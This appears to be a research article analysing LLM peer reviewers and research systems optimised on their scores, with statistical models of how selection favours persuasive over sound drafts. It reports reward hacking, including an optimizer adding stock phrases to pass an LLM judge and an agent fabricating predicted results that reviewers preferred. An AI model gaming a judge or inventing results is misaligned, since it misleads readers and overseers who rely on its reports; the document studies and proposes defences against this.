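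The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well review scores separate accepted papers from rejected ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding two points to every paper doesn't change the AUC. The AUC was 0.822 for the human scores and 0.710 for the AI scores.

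Baumann and colleagues correctly conclude that human ratings predict the decision better than AI ratings do, but this shows less than it seems to. The area chairs who made the decisions had read these same reviews, so the scores partly influenced the decisions they were used to predict. There were also more human reviews. ICLR papers had 3.9 reviews on average, and if the AI reviews were spread at random, a paper with both kinds would have about 2.5 human reviews and 1.4 AI ones.

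Suppose that every score were a random number and the area chairs simply accepted the papers with the highest averages. The correlation of each group's average with the overall average would be

human: √(2.5/3.9) ≈ 0.80  AI: √(1.4/3.9) ≈ 0.60

The human scores would predict the decisions better even though no reviewer had learned anything about the papers. If scores are roughly normally distributed, an advantage of this size would raise an AUC from 0.71 to about 0.77, an increase equal to half of the observed gap.

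The rest may reflect better human judgment, or area chairs may have discounted reviews that were obviously machine-written. Reviewers who pasted a model's text may also have chosen the scores themselves, in which case the "AI scores" reflect the judgment of careless humans. A fairer test would draw one review of each kind per paper and compare the scores with an outcome that the reviews did not influence, such as whether other researchers could reproduce the result.

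### Close to human scores and still moved by wording

Vasu and colleagues got a more favourable result on the 504 ICLR papers from their confidence experiment. For each paper, they held out one human reviewer, averaged the other human reviewers' scores, and measured how far the held-out human and the LLM reviewer each were from that average. They scaled all scores from 0 to 1 and defined alignment as 1 minus the distance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, the held-out humans 0.835, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791. On a 10-point scale, Claude was a little over one point from the human average, and a typical human was about one and a half points from it.

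This measure rewards caution. Let τ² be the variance between papers in the score that reviewers give on average, σ² the variance of individual reviewers around that score, and *m* the number of reviewers in the comparison average. The expected squared distance from that average is

σ² + σ²/*m* for a held-out human
τ² + σ²/*m* for a reviewer who gives every paper the overall mean

The second reviewer, who hasn't read anything, does better when τ² is smaller than σ², that is, when the scores of two human reviewers correlate below 0.5. The correlation probably is that low. Kim and colleagues cite two NeurIPS experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Beating the human baseline therefore doesn't prove good judgment.

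Claude's scores predicted the conference's decisions modestly better than chance, separating accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.71. Its reviews had no influence on those decisions, so the figure avoids the circularity in the comparison by Baumann and colleagues.

Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 also preferred the confident version of a paper seven times as often as the cautious one. Both findings can be true because alignment was measured only on papers in their original form. Few of these were heavily hedged, so a penalty for heavy hedging would hardly have affected their scores.

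Even a constant wording effect would be hard to detect this way. Claude's average scores for the two versions differed by 0.41 points. If wording had moved every original's score that much further from the human average, alignment would have dropped by about 0.05, to roughly the human level. If people also prefer confident prose, the shared preference raises alignment.

### Agreement is not a test of truth

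Human scores are a poor measure of whether a paper's claims are true, because human reviewers seldom check code or references either. If an LLM reviewer and the human reviewers all accept a fabricated paper's results and give it the same high score, the LLM has perfect alignment. A reviewer with tools that discovered the fabrication and gave the paper a 1 would have the worst possible alignment for that paper. GPT-5.5 had lower alignment than the held-out humans, although it found most of the planted errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*.

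Agreement with experts can be misleading even when it is measured on individual criticisms. Kim and colleagues wanted to test new models without asking scientists for another 469 hours of work, so they tried AI judges instead. The judges agreed with the experts on individual criticisms about as often as the experts agreed with each other. But in the resulting benchmark, the judges put 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms in the top category, while the scientists had put 60.0% there. The judges rated new reviews of a slightly smaller set of papers, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points. Kim and colleagues list the judges' leniency towards technically detailed criticisms as one of their weaknesses, so an AI judge may itself reward text that looks well supported.

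An LLM reviewer can also give the same score as experts without identifying their reasons for it. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, compared LLM reviews of 98 health-research outputs with specialists' private reports. They gave the models the experts' score as a hint and checked which papers the models then rated correctly. For papers that a model had initially underrated, the reviews covered more than three quarters of the experts' reasons for a higher score. For papers it had overrated, the reviews covered 24% of the reasons for a lower score when the model corrected its rating, and 20% when it didn't.

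The models were older open ones, such as Llama 3.1, and another model judged the coverage, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. The difference makes sense because authors describe the strengths of their work in the abstract, but a reviewer usually has to find the weaknesses without their help.

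## Research systems selected or trained on reviewer scores

A research system that writes its own papers can collect hundreds of scores from an LLM reviewer for each paper, while a conference may need only one. The system can draft many versions and keep the one with the highest score, or use the scores to train its writing model. If the reviewer slightly prefers confident wording, confident drafts will be overrepresented among those the system keeps, and a model trained on them will write more confidently in general. This can happen even if nobody intends to deceive, the system's instructions don't mention the preference, and its developers don't know about it.

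Research systems have used reviewer scores for selection or training since at least 2024. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how The AI Scientist, an early system that did research and wrote it up, evaluated each finished paper and stored the result for later rounds of research. In *CycleResearcher* (2024), according to the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a model called CycleReviewer learned to imitate human review scores, and its scores were then used as the reward for training a second model that generates manuscripts.

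### A model of keeping the best draft

A simple model shows how much such selection could favour persuasion. Its numbers are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose that

score = soundness + persuasiveness

Soundness is how well the evidence supports the claims, and persuasiveness is everything else about the text that affects the score. Both are in points on the reviewer's scale. Across a system's drafts, the two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.3 for soundness and 1 for persuasiveness. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.04.

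The best of 100 drafts scores about 2.51 standard deviations above the average draft. The two parts share this gain in proportion to their variances:

soundness: 2.51 × 0.3² / 1.04 ≈ 0.2 points
persuasiveness: 2.51 × 1² / 1.04 ≈ 2.4 points

Selecting drafts by reviewer score improves soundness, but it improves persuasiveness 11 times as much. Picking the soundest draft directly would raise soundness by 0.75 points. Writing more drafts hardly helps, since the highest-scoring of 1,000 is only 0.3 points sounder than average.

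The same reviewer selects well when the spreads are reversed. If soundness has a standard deviation of 1 and persuasiveness 0.3, keeping the best of 100 drafts raises soundness by 2.4 points and persuasiveness by 0.2. The reviewer weights the two equally in both cases, so the result depends on how much the drafts differ in each. A reviewer that does well on varied conference papers could therefore still do badly at choosing among a hundred versions of one paper.

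Assuming that persuasiveness and soundness are independent is probably too optimistic. Overclaiming makes a draft more persuasive but less sound, which produces a negative correlation. In the model, selection lowers soundness when the correlation is below −0.3. At −0.5, the draft selected from 100 is 2.4 points more persuasive than average and about 0.2 points less sound.

Selecting drafts by reviewer score does not change the model that writes them. Training the model on the selected drafts makes its average draft more like them, and the next round selects from the retrained model's drafts.

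### Why wording is cheaper to vary than results

Drafts of one project usually report the same experiments, so they can differ in soundness only in how well their claims fit those experiments. The evidence itself varies only if the system runs more experiments, which are expensive. Vats and colleagues paid about $65 per paper for five rounds of revision with new experiments, which took around nine hours on a large graphics processor. Rewrites in the paper-laundering experiment cost about 25 cents each, excluding the cost of reviewing them, so $65 would buy about 260.

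Unlike rewording, an experiment can also produce evidence against the paper's claims. A stronger baseline may show that the method doesn't work, which makes the paper more informative but probably lowers its score.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a commercial document review system optimized on an LLM judge's scores. An automatic optimizer repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an agent that looks for violations in contracts, and the judge checked whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The resulting instructions made the agent wrap every explanation in stock phrases that the judge was more likely to pass. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding violations did not change. Nobody had told the optimizer that such phrases would help. Wahi explains that imitating the phrasing was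 an easier way to raise the score than improving precision.

This is one episode in a field report, and the compliance test sets had fewer than 20 cases each. No single set that small can produce both percentages, so the number of explanations judged probably changed between the two measurements. The work is also very different from scientific papers. But the episode is a rare case in which somebody measured the quality of the work separately from the score, and only the score improved.

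### Rewriting with and without a reviewer's advice

Li, Wang and colleagues looked for a similar effect in research papers. Besides varying one aspect of presentation at a time, they had two models apply all six favourable changes at once, which they call joint rewriting. In one follow-up, they repeated the same rewrite a second and third time on every paper. In another, the rewriting model reviewed its first rewrite of each paper and used that review to guide a second. The table gives the average change from the original's score across five reviewing models.

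| Rewriting procedure | Claude Opus 4.8, standard prompt | Claude Opus 4.8, strict prompt | GPT-5.5, standard prompt | GPT-5.5, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One favourable change (average of six) | +0.19 | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| All six at once | +0.29 | +0.46 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Second pass, guided by a review | +0.40 | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Second pass, unguided | +0.41 | +0.62 | about +0.05 | about +0.07 |

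Joint rewriting raised scores when Claude Opus 4.8 did it, but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5's joint rewrites gained less than its single changes, so combining favourable changes doesn't reliably raise the score. For Claude, an unguided second pass added less than the first, and a third added little more. The guided second pass did slightly worse than the unguided one in all four columns. The differences are small, and the two procedures started from separately generated first versions, so the results don't show that the advice did harm, but they do suggest that it helped very little.

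One reason may be that the rewriting model could change only the text, while many reviewer complaints call for new experiments. The model was also told to tone down anything the reviewer called overstated, which makes the procedure a fairly honest form of revision but would also remove some of the wording that raises scores.

More importantly, these procedures involved no selection, since they counted each second version whether its score rose or fell. In the selection model, the whole gain comes from discarding the lower-scoring versions. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of selection more directly. Its system rewrites a paper, scores the new version, and continues from the best version so far, for up to 120 rounds. It scores papers on a rubric that an earlier search had chosen because it predicted how often other researchers would cite a paper within a year.

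The average rubric score of borderline papers rose by 3.33 points with the full search and by 1.46 points without the search. Clearly rejected papers gained 2.98 points, almost as much as borderline ones. The system could not run experiments or edit the tables, so the evidence in the rejected papers was as weak as before. The same rubric was used to choose the versions and measure the gain, so part of the increase is probably luck in the scoring.

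However, people also preferred the revised papers. Three readers with machine-learning experience compared each revision with the original without knowing which was which, and a majority chose the revision for 287 of 364 papers. Some of what the model rates as persuasiveness is therefore probably clearer writing, which is worth having. But the readers judged overall quality, so their votes can't show whether they found the revisions easier to follow or were won over by stronger claims. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee the scientific content stayed the same, and warn that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it.

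### Papers that LLM reviewers preferred and people did not

People disagreed with the LLM reviewer in *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which simulated several rounds of a conference using 100 real ICLR submissions and 100 papers that a research agent wrote on the same topics. To save time and money, the agent predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, so all of its papers were fabricated in the sense used earlier.

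The LLM reviewer gave the agent's papers an average score of 6.21 and the human papers 5.94. At a threshold of 6, it accepted 78% of the agent's papers and 49% of the human ones. The researchers then had people compare the 15 pairs in which the agent's paper had the largest lead. People chose the human paper in 56.7% of their judgments and the agent's in 33.3%. These percentages fit 30 judgments, with 17 for the human paper, 10 for the agent's and three undecided. That is too few to establish that people prefer the human papers, but enough to show that they didn't share the reviewer's strong preference. The reviewer was most likely to be wrong on the pairs with the largest gaps, so people might agree with it more often on the rest.

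The reviewer returned the papers it rejected for revision, along with its comments. After one revision, the agent's rejected papers had gained 0.30 points and the human ones 0.36. The reviewer had accepted all of the agent's papers after two revisions, but had still not accepted 5% of the human papers after five. Part of this improvement is regression to the mean, which also affected the rewriting experiments, and each rejected paper could be resubmitted up to five times.

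People who checked the revised papers found improvement on 81 (47%) of the 174 criticisms that a change of text could address. They set aside another 56 criticisms that rewording could not resolve. The reviewer's comments were therefore useful to a writer, even though its scores had favoured papers without real results. A criticism can point to a confusing paragraph or a missing explanation, and fixing it helps the reader whether or not anybody ran the experiment.

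Li, Gu and colleagues also found that human-written papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more words about problems such as bias and risk. The agent's papers, which discussed such subjects in a positive tone, scored higher with more of these words. These are correlations, and papers about risks may differ from others in many ways. But if the tone itself affects the score, a system trained on these scores would learn to present limitations as good news, making it harder for readers to find out where a method fails.

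### Writers and reviewers from the same family

In the main *LLM-REVal* experiment, both the research agent and the reviewer were DeepSeek models, so the reviewer may have favoured its own family's style. However, that can't fully explain the preference, because Li, Gu and colleagues found the same patterns with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 as reviewers.

The joint rewrites also showed no sign that reviewers favor rewrites by models from their own family. When Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the papers, Claude Sonnet 5 raised its scores by only 0.19 points under either prompt, while GPT-5 mini, a competitor's model, raised its scores by 0.47 under the standard prompt and 0.83 under the strict one. When GPT-5.5 rewrote papers using guidance from its own reviews and then scored the results in new reviews, the average score fell slightly. The paper-laundering experiment did find larger gains with reviewers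 from the rewriter's family, so the effect seems to depend on the particular models.

A developer who trains a writing system on scores from one company's model and tests it with another company's model is only partly protected against rewarding unsupported writing. The test exposes habits that only the first model rewards, but not habits that both reward. Similarly, averaging a panel's scores doesn't remove the errors its members share.

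*CycleResearcher* used a separately trained second reward model to check its papers' scores. The two models' average scores differed by 0.14 points and their acceptance rates by 2.42 percentage points. The paper took this as a sign that the system had learned genuine research skills and was not merely exploiting its reward model. But both models learned from reviews how to score papers. If human reviewers tend to reward confident claims, both models will have learned to do the same, and their agreement is not evidence that the claims are true.

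### Current systems that revise with new experiments

Newer systems can respond to criticism by doing more research. In the selection model, this increases the variation in soundness between papers, and selecting by score works well when that variation is large.

| System | Effect of the LLM review | What the system can change |
|---|---|---|
| AppliedScientist | Its criticisms guide the next revision | Code, experiments and text |
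| *ScientistTwo* (2026) | Revision continues until the score reaches 8 or the budget runs out | Additional experiments and text |
| *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) | Its criticisms shape the next step of the research | The direction of the research |

A rule like the one in *ScientistTwo* rewards repeated attempts as well as quality. Suppose a paper deserves a 7.5 and each review adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single review gives it an 8 or more 16% of the time, but at least one of five reviews does 58% of the time, even if the revisions in between change nothing. Requiring a second, fresh review to confirm the 8 would remove most of this advantage. *DiscoveryAgent* optimizes less for the score, because it relies on written criticism and doesn't call the reviewer while exploring a dataset. But it writes a new reviewing prompt for every task, so the standard can differ between runs.

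Vats and colleagues took 25 rejected and 5 borderline ICLR papers with public code and had an agent revise each one five times, running new experiments where the reviews called for them. The reviewer that guided the revisions gave the originals an average score of 5.37 and the best revision of each paper an average of 6.53, a gain of 1.16. Scores from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not used during the revisions, rose by 0.65.

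The outside reviewer's smaller gain may mean that some of the changes raised only the guiding reviewer's scores, though the two may also use the scale differently. Taking the best of five revisions inflates both gains if each reviewer's own scores were used to pick the best one. With noise of 0.5 points per review, the highest of five scores would average 0.58 points above the paper's true level even if the revisions improved nothing. But average scores rose from round to round under both reviewers, so noise can't explain the whole gain.

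By Vats and colleagues' count, the agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. This is a reasonable result for a system that can add baselines and experiments but is instructed to keep the paper's central contribution. However, their execution category includes missing baselines and weak evidence as well as unsupported claims and unclear writing, so the total doesn't show how many papers gained evidence and how many gained better explanations. An agent can resolve an unsupported claim by running the missing experiment or by deleting the claim. Both improve the paper, but only running the experiment produces new knowledge.

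Papers also improved more with fresh reviews than when the agent received the same general instructions every round. Advice made little difference in joint rewriting, and the ability to run experiments could explain why the results differ. But only the reviewer that guided the revisions scored both groups of papers, and it might give higher scores to revisions that followed its advice. The Stanford reviewer did not score the comparison group.

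The guiding reviewer searched the literature and read the manuscript but did not see the code or the results files. The agent had instructions to run its experiments, but the reviewer would have given a made-up table the same score as a real one. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that passing an automated review does not establish that a research claim is valid.

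*CycleResearcher* reports checking its gains with a second reward model, *APRES* with human readers, and *AppliedScientist* with an outside LLM reviewer. All three checks rely on the paper's text alone. Reviewers' soundness ratings don't solve this problem, because changes in wording moved those ratings too. Measuring soundness separately would require comparing a random sample of everything a system wrote with the papers the score selected, and checking the claims in both groups against code, logs and new runs. If the selected papers had higher scores but their claims were supported no more often, the system would have been selecting for persuasion.

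### Rewards tied to checkable facts

Developers can also change the reward. In the selection model, giving soundness 3.3 times its current weight would raise the soundness gain from 0.2 to about 0.5 points, compared with 0.75 under perfect selection. This only works if the reviewer can measure soundness, and for many claims a text-only reviewer can't, so part of the reward would have to come from checks that don't depend on how the text sounds.

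Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewner & InternAdvocate*, built a reference check into the training of two models, one that writes reviews and one that writes authors' replies to reviews. During training, each model searches an index of about 593,000 computer-science papers, and software compares every reference in the finished text with a record of the search results. Even one reference that doesn't match lowers the whole text's score by a point, however well the text reads.

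This measure gives a penalty of −1 for an unmatched reference. The trained reviewer averaged 0.86, and the model it started from averaged −0.82. If a review with no unmatched references scores +1, about 93% of the trained model's reviews had none, compared with about 9% before training. The improvement is large, but the model was tested on the same measure it was trained to maximise. The measure is also stricter than a test for invented references, because it penalises citing a real paper that the model remembered without looking it up. It doesn't check whether the retrieved paper supports the remark that cites it.

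Imitation is hard to avoid entirely. Another component of the reward, ranging from −2 to 2, measures how closely the text resembles one by a human expert, so it would not penalise a blind spot that human reviewers share. The other components cover format, length and the number of searches. Su and colleagues penalise too many searches as well as too few, because a model could otherwise exploit even a factual reward by searching without end. They limit the number of references for similar reasons.

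*REM-CTX* (2026) rewards a reviewing model for remarks that match details of a paper's figures and outside evidence about its novelty. This encourages the reviewer to use material that a text-only reviewer lacks. But another language model describes the figures, and trained classifiers judge whether a remark matches the description, so errors by any of these models can make the reward inaccurate.

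These rewards make reviewers more careful about their own claims, but none of them rewards a paper's author for having real results. The trained reviewer in *InternReviewer* could not check a paper's references, because Su and colleagues removed the reference lists before training. A comparable reward for a system that writes papers would depend on whether each cited work exists and whether each number in a table matches a log and can be reproduced with the submitted script. The conference or developer would have to keep those logs where the writing system can't alter them.

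Such checks could work as a veto instead of adding points. Wahi recommends that a failed mechanical check always override a language model's approval. A sufficiently persuasive draft then can't make up for a failed check, as it could under a points system, although the reviewer still chooses among the drafts that pass. A writer could also avoid failing by making fewer checkable claims, so the rule would need to count a central claim without a log or script as a failure too.
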